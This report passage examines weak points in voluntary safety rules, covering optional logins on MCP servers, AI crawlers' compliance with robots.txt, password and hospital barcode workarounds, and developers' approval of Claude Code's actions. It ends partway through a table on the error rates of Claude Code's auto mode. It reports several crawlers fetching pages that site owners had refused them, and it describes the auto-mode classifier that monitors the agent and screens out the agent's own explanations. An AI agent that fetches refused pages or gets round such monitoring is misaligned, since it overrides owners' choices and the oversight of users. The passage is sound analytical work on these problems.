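The July 2026 revision addresses an attack in which a client confuses one authorisation server with another, a particular risk for an AI application that connects to many services. If a reply identifies the server that sent it, the client must now check that identity before redeeming a one-time code. But the revision only recommends that servers include their identity, and if a server neither includes it nor has advertised that it will, the client may proceed. The maintainers expect to make including it compulsory later. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement also deprecated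 automatic registration, though it still works. Descope, a company that sells login software, wrote that authorisation stayed mostly the same and that the additions made official what mature systems were already doing.

All four revisions of the specification kept the sentence that makes authorisation optional. Some tools are meant for the public, so there is good reason not to require a login everywhere. A server that searches a museum's online catalogue, for example, may need limits on heavy use but doesn't need to identify its users. The maintainers could still have required a login for any remote server that reads private data or changes something, but they left that decision to whoever runs the server.

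### Who controls the protocol

Anthropic created MCP, but anyone can propose a change to it. In July 2025 the project introduced a formal proposal process, modelled on those of open-source projects such as Python (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Maintainers review the proposals, and a small group of Lead Maintainers makes the final decision. MCP's governance rules give Lead Maintainers a veto and reserve the role for the project's founders, who can be replaced only by succession. Members take part as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat.

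On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the founding members. The foundation gave MCP a legal home outside Anthropic but left its maintainers in charge of it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, the Linux Foundation would not dictate MCP's technical direction.

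This arrangement is much faster than a traditional committee. The maintainers froze the text of the July 2026 revision on 21 May and allowed about ten weeks for developers to test it, whereas an ISO standard needs 38 weeks for its votes and consultations alone. They also introduced a rule that a proposal can't become final until the project has a matching test. The project uses these tests to score its official libraries, which many developers build on (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But a company can still install an up-to-date library and run a server without a login.

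MCP's faster process leaves some people less represented. ISO's national votes at least give a formal role to countries and interests beyond the companies selling a product. Anyone can submit a proposal to MCP, including people whose records can be reached through an MCP server, but few of them will know that the protocol exists.

### What researchers found on live servers

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published one of the most detailed studies of MCP logins. They used two search engines that index internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible servers, sent each one an MCP greeting, and counted 7,973 live remote servers. A manual check of 100 found only one that did not belong.

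| Login method | Servers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A fixed key works like a shared password. It can be enough for one person's server, but it gives users no standard way to log in or to approve what an application does.

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the servers without a login, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% in the first row is not the share of servers leaking private data. One server in the selection was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. It exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The study doesn't give the size of the selection, so readers can't estimate how common such cases are.

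The count of servers is also uncertain. The researchers later examined 1,118 OAuth servers by hand and set aside 387 as duplicates, such as several copies of one service. If duplicates were equally common in the full sample, it would contain far fewer than 7,973 separate services, and the share without a login could be higher or lower.

Those 1,118 servers were the ones that advertised automatic registration, which the researchers needed for their tests. After removing the duplicates, they excluded 32 servers that turned out to need no login, 573 that they couldn't test and 7 that behaved abnormally. This left 119. Every one had at least one confirmed flaw, and the researchers counted 325 flaws in all, or about 2.7 per server. (Their figures for the individual types add up to 335, but the difference is too small to affect the result.)

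| Type of flaw | Servers affected | Share of 119 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting new client applications without proper checks | 115 | 96.6% |
| Weak protection for applications on users' devices, such as missing PKCE checks or unclear consent pages | 102 | 85.7% |
| General OAuth mistakes, such as accepting a one-time code twice | 34 | 28.6% |
| Losing protection when the MCP server connects to another service for the user | 18 | 15.1% |

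Many of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's session, though often only after tricking the user into opening a link and approving a request. The researchers confirmed the flaws using their own accounts and stopped before accessing anyone else's data. Nine of the flaws they reported have entries in CVE, the public register of security vulnerabilities.

The result is serious for the 119 servers, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest. The researchers chose servers with automatic registration, where the most common flaw occurs, so the 96.6% figure can't apply to the other 1,310 OAuth servers. The 573 untestable servers included 316 with strict corporate access controls, which may well have been better protected.

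OAuth systems in general also commonly have at least one weakness. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 OAuth login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. The difference is clearer for PKCE, which could be bypassed at 43% of the providers that supported it, whereas 68% of the MCP servers failed to enforce it properly. The two studies tested different kinds of system, but the PKCE figures suggest that MCP servers were worse than usual in at least one important way.

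Under the earlier test for bypass, a server without a login does not bypass MCP's specification, because the specification makes the login optional. This is true even of the exposed customer database, though its owner may have broken data-protection law or its own security policy. The most common flaws among the OAuth servers did not necessarily break a rule either, because the specification only recommends PKCE enforcement and limits on automatic registration. Zhou and colleagues want both to become requirements. Accepting a one-time code twice does break OAuth's rules, but only 6 of the 119 servers did so.

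### How far to trust other counts

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. That includes servers with fixed tokens, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, not 40.55%. More worryingly, 687 tools across 640 servers appeared, from their names and descriptions, to let a caller run commands on the server's machine without logging in, and there are few good reasons to offer that to the public.

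Security companies, including Knostic and Censys, have also published scans of exposed MCP servers. These companies sell security products or data about exposed systems, so they have a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Their scans can still be accurate, but a server that lists its tools to strangers doesn't necessarily let them use those tools or reach private data.

Automated scanners that look for flaws in MCP servers are less reliable still. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 different servers and got more than 37,000 of them running for tests. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts were correct in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. The scanners also often disagreed with one another.

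This doesn't mean that fewer than half of the servers are risky. Suppose each server has four alerts and each alert has an independent 50% chance of being correct. The chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

If each server has only one alert, the figure is 50%. False alerts may also cluster on the same servers, so the error rate alone isn't enough to calculate the true share. Zhou and colleagues avoided much of this problem by checking all 379 of their tool's alerts by hand and discarding 54.

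A login also can't protect users from changes to the server itself. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined a public MCP registry and found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed their advertised description, software packages or address. About 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of these changes may be ordinary updates or moves to a new hosting company. But the registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions, so a user who approved a tool in March can't easily check there whether it still does the same thing in September.

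### What NIST and the IETF have done

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on AI agents, systems that use a model to take actions through tools. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on the security of agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Also in February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could use existing standards such as OAuth to identify agents and control their access. These early documents gather evidence and propose work, but none of them sets requirements for an MCP server.

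The IETF has had much more influence on MCP, mostly through work it did for other purposes. It published its specification for automatic registration in 2015 and the one for requesting a token for a particular server in 2020. In April 2025 it published a method for a server to tell clients where to log in. MCP added this method to its rules in the June revision, and Parecki, who explained that revision, had co-written the IETF document.

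The July 2026 specification relies on OAuth 2.1 and the new method for identifying clients, and cites both as IETF drafts. If the IETF changes them, MCP's maintainers will have to update their specification or let it differ from the IETF's versions. IETF participants have also submitted drafts about identifying and authorising AI agents. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no formal standing until an IETF group adopts it.

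### How MCP compares with NAT

| | NAT | MCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original purpose | Short-term relief from an address shortage | Connecting an AI application to tools, at first mainly on the same computer |
| Why it spread | A site could install it alone and benefit immediately | One server can work with many AI applications |
| Gap in the first version | Few rules for how boxes should behave | No compulsory login for remote servers |
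| Wait for common rules | 13 years | Less than five months |
| Effect of the gap | Boxes behaved differently | Some servers have a sound login, others a weak one or none |
| Who bears the cost | Mainly application developers and their users | People whose data or accounts a server can reach |
| Who can revise it | The IETF, which held back for years | A small group of maintainers, who have revised it four times |

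The main difference between MCP and NAT is that MCP's maintainers have both the authority and the desire to improve it. The IETF could have written rules for NAT much earlier, but many of its members didn't want to encourage NAT. MCP's maintainers want people to use their protocol, so they gain from fixing it. They also had OAuth to build on, whereas the IETF had to work out how NAT boxes should behave.

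Frequent revision can also cause problems. A developer who followed the March 2025 rules had to rethink the server's role when the rules changed in June. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute the flaws they found to rapid changes in the specification and the market, and suggest that many developers built only enough of the login to make it work. This is plausible, but they didn't compare servers built under different revisions. Such a comparison could show whether newer rules make servers safer or just confuse developers.

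NAT's faults were also easier to notice. When a call failed or a game wouldn't connect, users complained and developers had a reason to find a fix. An MCP server with no login works smoothly for its users, but it also lets intruders in. In the adoption rule's terms, a login adds to the operator's burden, while much of the benefit goes to the people whose data it protects.

The maintainers also can't update servers that other people run. They deprecated automatic registration in July 2026, but their new policy requires them to wait at least 12 months before removing a deprecated feature, and operators can keep running old software after that. The companies that make AI applications have more leverage because they can refuse to connect to unsafe servers, much as browser makers pressured websites to encrypt. They could reject an OAuth server that fails basic checks, since its operator has already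 decided that access needs to be controlled. They can't reject every server without a login, because some are public for good reason.

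## AI crawlers and the robots.txt convention

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away from some or all of their pages. It is a convention for website access, not a safety standard, but researchers have measured compliance with it by writing a rule, waiting for programs to visit and reading the server's log. They need no company's permission to do this. Most safety requirements concern work inside a company, where outsiders can't run such a test. Obeying robots.txt also takes less effort, since a company mainly gives up some pages, whereas a safety standard can require months of engineering. The compliance rates below therefore show how companies treat a request they are free to refuse, but they are a poor guide to how often companies follow safety standards.

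### A request without enforcement

A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and downloads the pages it finds. The first one appeared in 1993. Robots.txt followed in 1994, when search engines were beginning to use crawlers and site owners wanted a way to limit the load on their servers. The IETF published the convention as RFC 9309 in 2022, after 28 years of use. A file can be as short as this:

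```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /secret/
```

In the first two lines, the site's owner asks GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, not to fetch anything. The asterisk stands for every crawler not named in the file, and in the last line the owner asks those crawlers to avoid one folder.

A crawler is supposed to read robots.txt before it fetches anything else. But the server doesn't check later requests against the file, so a crawler that ignores it still gets the pages. A crawler also supplies its own name, known as a user agent, and can give a false one.

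### What AI changed

Search engines and site owners both gained from the old arrangement, because search engines sent visitors to the pages they copied. AI companies crawl for more purposes, and some use a separate crawler for each. OpenAI has GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for its search index, and ChatGPT-User for opening pages when needed to answer a user's question.

To refuse training, a site owner has to know the names of all the relevant crawlers, and many owners don't. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, 75% of those artists said they would likely use it. Yet of 293 artists with Squarespace sites, only 17% had turned on the simple switch that Squarespace offers for refusing AI crawlers. The lack of a rule against AI crawlers is therefore weak evidence that an owner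 consents to training.

Companies also disagree about whether fetching a page at a user's request counts as crawling. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to its ChatGPT-User fetcher because a person starts each visit. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its earlier promise that the fetcher would obey the file. Perplexity and Google take a similar view of their own fetchers, while Anthropic says its fetcher obeys robots.txt.

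OpenAI's argument has some force, because a web browser doesn't check robots.txt and an assistant that opens one page for one person is doing much the same job. But the person may read only the assistant's answer and never see the page or its adverts, in which case the owner pays to serve the page without gaining a reader. The comparison with a browser is also weaker when the assistant, not the user, chooses which pages to open.

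### Three files on one busy site

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, collected 40 days of traffic from 36 websites at their university, including visits from 130 bots that identified themselves. They also ran an experiment on one busy site. After a baseline period with few restrictions, they put up three increasingly strict robots.txt files for two weeks each. They first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then asked most bots to visit only one folder, and finally asked most bots to stay off the site. The university exempted eight crawlers, most of them run by search engines, from the second and third files.

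Compliance here is the share of requests that robots.txt allowed. Under the total ban, bots could request only robots.txt itself, so a bot that made one request for that file and nine for other pages would score 10%.

| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | One folder only | Stay out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI training crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
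| Crawlers for search marketing tools | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Browsers run by scripts | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average, including types not shown | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. The averages support this, but AI assistants and training crawlers complied best with the strictest file. The results for the 30-second rule also overstate how much bots obeyed it, because many already waited that long between requests before the rule was introduced. Since the files were tested one after another, the experiment can't separate the effect of a stricter rule from other changes over those weeks.

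Some rows are weak evidence about their type of bot. The scores for AI assistants are identical to those of ChatGPT-User, so that row in effect describes a single bot. Search engines scored 19% under the total ban, although all five search crawlers with individual results scored at least 36%. Other crawlers must have pulled the average down, perhaps including some that were exempt from the ban. The researchers also dropped any bot that made fewer than five visits under any one of the files. A bot that read the ban once and left would be missing from the results, which makes bots in general look less compliant.

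Many bots never fetched the new rules. In the total-ban experiment, 15 of 47 bots did not request robots.txt. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. A bot that has not fetched the current file could break a new rule without its operator having decided to.

Some crawlers use other bots' names, which further complicates the results. The researchers looked for bots that sent at least 90% of their requests from one network and treated requests from other networks as probable fakes. They found probable fakes for 18 bots, but the numbers were small, such as 33 of 9,103 requests in Googlebot's name and 381 of 15,132 in the name of Baidu's crawler. The university already filtered out some impostors, so other sites may see more. Impostors could explain a few lapses by well-known bots, but not most of the non-compliance. Crawlers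 that pose as ordinary browsers are harder to detect because they don't count as bots.

### Why another study found better behaviour

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites, one with a robots.txt file that banned all crawlers and one with a file that banned AI crawlers by name. Over six months, nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted by the researchers, and seven complied with the file. Six of those seven belonged to operators that had publicly promised to comply, and the seventh was Meta's. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its crawler, Bytespider, read the file but did not comply. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, but it complied when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open their pages.

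The two studies overlap on six crawlers, and under a total ban they agree on five:

| Crawler | Kim and colleagues: compliant requests | Liu and colleagues: obeyed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 100% | Yes |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 100% | Yes |
| Amazonbot | 100% | Yes |
| ChatGPT-User | 100% | Yes, apart from the one visit |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 3% | No |
| Applebot | 4% | Yes |

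Apple's guidance to site owners may explain why Applebot differs. If a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot. The university's strict files named Googlebot and let it in, whereas the files on the two small sites gave it no such permission. Applebot may therefore have followed Apple's published policy in both studies. It would still have broken RFC 9309 at the university, because the RFC requires a crawler that isn't named to follow the rules under the asterisk.

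The rest of the apparent conflict comes from what each study counted. Liu and colleagues mostly tested whether the main AI companies' crawlers obeyed a complete ban that never changed. The university averages also cover partial bans, new rules and thousands of requests from scripts that anyone can run. Liu and colleagues also found poor compliance among smaller operators. Of the 23 third-party crawlers they identified that fetch pages for apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never requested robots.txt.

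In late 2024 and early 2025, the large AI companies that had promised to respect a total ban in robots.txt mostly did so, while small operators mostly ignored it. But the two test sites held only basic text and images, which gave operators little reason to break the rules.

### TollBit's figures for 2026

More recent figures come from TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing and so benefits if publishers believe that robots.txt doesn't work. PPC Land reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached pages those sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them.

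TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whether or not the operator has promised to follow robots.txt. This makes the count simple, but it depends on how many site owners have written a rule, because requests to sites without one can't count as bypasses. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

Whether ChatGPT-User's visits also meet this report's test for bypass depends on whether the requirement is the RFC's or the site owner's. Whether RFC 9309 covers fetches that a user requests is debatable. But an owner who disallows ChatGPT-User by name clearly means to keep it out, and if it fetches the page anyway, nothing else serves that purpose. Where this is widespread, it is a bypass of the owners' requests, even if OpenAI is right about the RFC.

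The same program had a perfect score under the university's total ban in early 2025. The methods differ too much to measure the change, but the timing fits OpenAI's withdrawal of its promise that December. This is probably the part of the case most relevant to voluntary safety commitments, because a company can keep a promise until it withdraws it, and a study done before then will overstate later compliance.

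### A clearer way to refuse

Around the start of 2025, the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group to let owners say how others may use their pages, not only whether crawlers may fetch them. One draft defines the uses, and another explains how to attach an owner's choice to a page. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, August 2026) defines training as using material to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. Its definition of search requires a link to the original page and excludes summaries. Keller and Thomson say that their specification doesn't ensure that anyone follows a preference.

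The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for both documents, but neither is finished. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has largely settled its definitions of training and search but is still arguing over a broader category that would include AI-generated answers.

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A site owner could refuse training by every participating company at once by adding a group to robots.txt under the name `__usage_ai-training`. Anthropic has started work on it, OpenAI promises support in the coming months, Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027, and Google is aiming for 2027.

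The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where people submit more than 1,000 such drafts a year. Cooper points out that it may still become a de facto standard because the four companies dominate search and AI. As with NAT, companies may deploy it before the IETF endorses it, though this time they have at least agreed on a common behaviour first.

The proposal covers training but not search or AI answers. According to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*, Google plans to treat a refusal of training as also covering the use of pages in Gemini's answers, unless the owner sets Google's own control separately. An owner who objects only to training could therefore lose links and visitors from Gemini.

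Publishers have objected too. In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR accuses the companies of forcing through an unreviewed draft and assuming they may train on anything whose owner hasn't refused. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive notes that none of them has promised not to buy scraped copies of pages whose owners have refused. That is a serious gap, because a company could honour every refusal it receives and still train on those pages.

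Digiday also reports that only 0.15% of about 1 billion requests from the four companies were for robots.txt, and presents this as evidence that crawlers rarely check the file. This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because a crawler that reads the file once and then fetches hundreds of permitted pages will always have a low percentage. The requests went to just over 50 publisher properties in 30 days, so 0.15% comes to nearly 1,000 checks per property per day.

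### Identifying bots and blocking them

An owner who doesn't want to rely on goodwill can have the server refuse a crawler's requests, but the server first has to recognise the crawler. Some operators publish the internet addresses their crawlers use, so a server can reject a visitor that claims to be GPTBot but comes from a different address. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a stronger check, in which the operator signs each request with a secret key and the website verifies the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature identifies the sender but doesn't guarantee that the sender will respect the owner's wishes, and a crawler posing as a person won't sign its requests.

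In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found that at least 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked requests from two of Anthropic's user agents. Only 2% of those sites also named the two agents in robots.txt, so studies that look only at robots.txt files miss many site owners who object to AI crawlers.

Network providers can block crawlers for many sites at once. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers and AI agents by default on pages with adverts, for domains new to its service. Cloudflare can change behaviour without a statute or a finished standard, as browser makers did when they pushed websites to encrypt. Publishers that block crawlers may lose readers. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of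 refusing AI crawlers through robots.txt.

Blocking works least well against companies that use one crawler for both search and training, because a site that blocks it may vanish from search results. In July Cloudflare planned to block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot for customers who refuse training. But since September, according to MediaNews' *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI* (2026), Cloudflare has offered a setting that lets these crawlers keep indexing pages for search. The setting states the refusal of training in robots.txt, so owners who choose it again rely on the companies to honour a request.

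## Safety steps that users work around

People are most likely to skip or rush a safety step when it slows them down every time, they rarely see it prevent anything, and a quicker way is available. Unlike a company, which can decide once whether its crawler will obey robots.txt, a nurse who has to scan patients' wristbands or a programmer who has to approve an AI agent's commands makes that choice dozens of times a day, usually while trying to finish something else.

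Safety researchers distinguish work as prescribed, which is what a procedure describes, from work as done, which is what people do with the time and equipment they have. A designer who knows only the procedure may assume that a nurse's scanner is charged and the patient is awake, but the nurse has to give the medicine even when neither is true. People may work around a step because they are careless, but also because nobody fitted the step to the job.

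### Password rules

Many organisations based their password rules on NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, first published in 2004. NIST measured a password's strength in bits, each of which doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. It credited a rule requiring capitals and non-letters with six extra bits, or 64 times as many guesses, though it warned that people would often just put the required characters at the beginning or end. NIST's earlier advice also favoured regular password changes, according to ISACA's *NIST's New Password Rule Book*. By 2010, such changes had been a staple of computer security for over 25 years, according to *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010).

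Regular password changes are meant to lock out anyone who has stolen a password. If a thief steals a password in January and the owner changes it in March, the thief loses access. But this works only if the thief can't guess the new password from the old one, and nobody had measured how often that was possible.

Zhang and colleagues studied password changes at the University of North Carolina, where everyone had to choose a new password every three months. Each one needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a special character, and could not repeat a password from the past year. The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, without usernames, and recovered 31,075 of them. They then analyzed the 7,752 accounts where they had recovered at least one password that the owner later replaced.

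Their program took an old password and tried the small changes people tend to make, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or "dance#7" into "dance#78". Using up to three changes in a row from a list of 534, it found a later password in 41% of accounts, in an average of under three seconds each. This assumes the attacker can test guesses freely, for instance on a stolen encrypted file. A website that locks an account after a few wrong guesses is harder to attack, but a version of the program limited to one change from a list of 50 still broke 17% of accounts, needing fewer than five guesses on average when it succeeded.

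Stronger passwords gave little protection. The program broke 54% of accounts in the weakest fifth and 22% in the next fifth, but 40 to 44% in each of the three strongest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who put effort into a good password may be reluctant to invent another one three months later.

The 41% excludes accounts for which the researchers recovered no usable password. If the program would have failed on all of those, the share falls to about 31%. The study also had no comparison group without forced changes, so it can't show whether the policy led people to choose weaker passwords. A thief using this program would still have lost access to more than half of the accounts. But every user had to change passwords four times a year for that protection, and it failed against a simple program in roughly a third of accounts or more.

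These users followed the university's rules. Every password they chose was new and long enough, with the required mix of characters. Like neural networks that pass structural coverage tests, the passwords met the requirement as written without achieving its purpose. The earlier test for bypass can miss such cases because its first step is to check whether a requirement went unmet in practice.

NIST reversed its advice in 2017, saying that organisations should no longer require regular password changes but must force one if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. It explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and often just increase a number in the old one. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now prohibit organisations that follow them from requiring regular changes or mixtures of character types. These organisations must instead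 require at least 15 characters when a password is the only protection. Computers do much of the work that the old rules left to users, because organisations must reject passwords on a list of common or stolen ones, limit wrong guesses and allow password managers.

Bill Burr, who wrote the original password advice, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted it because the rules were too complicated for people to follow. Gillin (2017), writing for IBM, replied by blaming people rather than the advice. This is unconvincing because the advice has to work for the people who choose the passwords, and NIST had predicted some of their shortcuts from the start.

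### Barcodes at the bedside

Many hospitals use barcodes to check medicines before a patient takes them. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares them with the order. If something doesn't match, the nurse can correct the mistake or override the alert and give a reason. The nurse can also override the check if a barcode won't scan.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied the use of these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, attended meetings and helped one hospital analyse how its barcode process could fail. They also examined a month of records from four of the hospitals, covering about 308,000 doses.

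The study found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, nurses recorded a medicine as taken before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, staff added or altered a step. For example, some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on clipboards, door frames or their belts and scanned those, so the computer confirmed a patient's identity even though nobody had checked it at the bedside.

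The researchers traced these workarounds to 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms. Wristbands got soaked, torn or chewed. Staff had seen some batteries fail, so they charged them continually, which made them fail sooner. On some medicines, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it.

Nurses overrode the barcode check for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient identifications. About three-quarters of the medicine overrides were recorded only as a scanning failure. For 60% of the patient overrides, the wristband was missing or unreadable. Only 35 of the 31,772 medicine overrides were categorized as cases where scanning was slower or harder than another method. But the nurses supplied these reasons themselves, and it is easier to report a broken barcode than to admit being in a hurry.

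The override rates don't measure how common workarounds were, because an override may be the right decision in an emergency and a nurse who scans a spare barcode leaves a normal record. Direct observation can find more workarounds. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a study at a Norwegian hospital in which researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines and saw departures from policy in more than half of their observations.

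The checks still caught many mistakes. Koppel and colleagues report that in one year, alerts at four hospitals apparently led staff to change what they were doing 23,828 times, or nearly four times for every 1,000 checks. If we assume, for illustration, that a check takes ten seconds, nurses spend about 42 minutes checking for each mistake caught this way. Patients would probably consider that time worthwhile, but nurses mostly experience the delays.

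Poon, Keohane and colleagues measured the benefit more directly in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010). Observers at one hospital watched staff give 14,041 doses, some on units that used barcodes with an electronic medication record and some on units that did not.

| | Without the system | With the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors other than wrong timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
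| Potentially harmful errors other than wrong timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying out orders | 6.1% | 0% |

The study can't separate the effects of scanning and the electronic record. The Hospitalist adds that the study measured potential rather than actual harm, and compared units that adopted the system early with units that adopted it late. Even so, potentially harmful errors fell by about half, and it is unlikely that every nurse followed every step. A safety step can improve safety even if people work around it quite often.

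Koppel and colleagues concluded that repeating the rules or adding new ones might not reduce workarounds. They recommended repairing equipment and changing procedures until following the policy was easier than avoiding it. Some hospitals in the study did this, and several workarounds became less common.

### Unapproved AI tools at work

An employer that restricts AI tools adds a step to people's work. Employees have to check whether a tool is approved, and perhaps wait for permission, when they could open a free chatbot in seconds.

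Surveys suggest that many workers use AI tools without waiting for their employer's approval, but the share depends on whether the question is about unapproved or banned tools. In late 2023 Salesforce, which sells AI software, surveyed more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries. Of those who used generative AI at work, about 55% had used tools their employer had not approved, and about 40% had used tools their employer had banned. The first figure includes people who broke no rule, because their employer had no AI policy.

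For a larger survey published in 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries through online panels. Nearly half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, for example by putting company information into public tools.

Both surveys rely on people reporting their own behaviour, and some will hide rule-breaking even in an anonymous survey. Yes-or-no questions also don't record how serious a breach was. An employee who once pasted a press release into a chatbot counts the same as one who uploads customer records every week. The surveys support the claim that unapproved use is common, but they provide little evidence of how much harm it does.

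### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. At first, it requested approval by default for every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. These approvals are meant to stop the agent from, say, deleting a database the developer wanted to keep.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless and useful, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users fail to read them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they seem to pay more attention when reviewing a whole task.

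Anthropic also directly tested how closely people check approval requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

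Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh. They worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers normally are. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product. The true rate for developers at work could be much higher than 13.6%, but these limitations would not explain the fall during a session as easily.

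Many Claude Code users have turned off some or all of its permission requests. As of mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Almost half had created rules that approve certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything.

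Experienced users are more likely to approve everything automatically. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, but also notes, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may simply be changing a default they dislike. People who dislike giving an agent freedom may also stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, which would raise the figure even if nobody changed their habits.

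Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research. Some of them may now supervise the agent instead of approving its actions in advance, which could work well for mistakes they can undo but not for a deleted database.

Turning off the approval requests doesn't bypass a standard, because Anthropic offers the setting and no outside rule requires the requests. It would if an employer or a law required a person to review each action, as the EU AI Act's human-oversight duty might for some high-risk systems. A developer who approved every request without reading it would then resemble the benefits official who approves the day's list with one click.

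### Redesigning the approval

Designers can fix an approval step by making it impossible to complete without paying attention. Some login systems used to show a code on both the user's computer and their phone, and ask the user to check that the two matched before pressing "approve". Many people pressed it without comparing the codes. Attackers exploited this by sending repeated requests until someone approved one to stop the interruptions. NIST no longer accepts this method. Users now have to transfer the code from one device to the other, which they can't do without seeing it.

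Copying a code suits a login that happens a few times a day, but a developer who had to do it for each of several hundred commands would probably turn the checks off. Anthropic instead removed most of the requests with "auto mode", which it introduced in March 2026 and made the default for new Claude Code sessions on its paid individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

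In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because the developer can inspect and undo the edits. A second AI model, called a classifier, reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands and anything that affects systems outside the project. It first does a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower check of anything flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

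Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates of the original version:

| Test | First check only | Both checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
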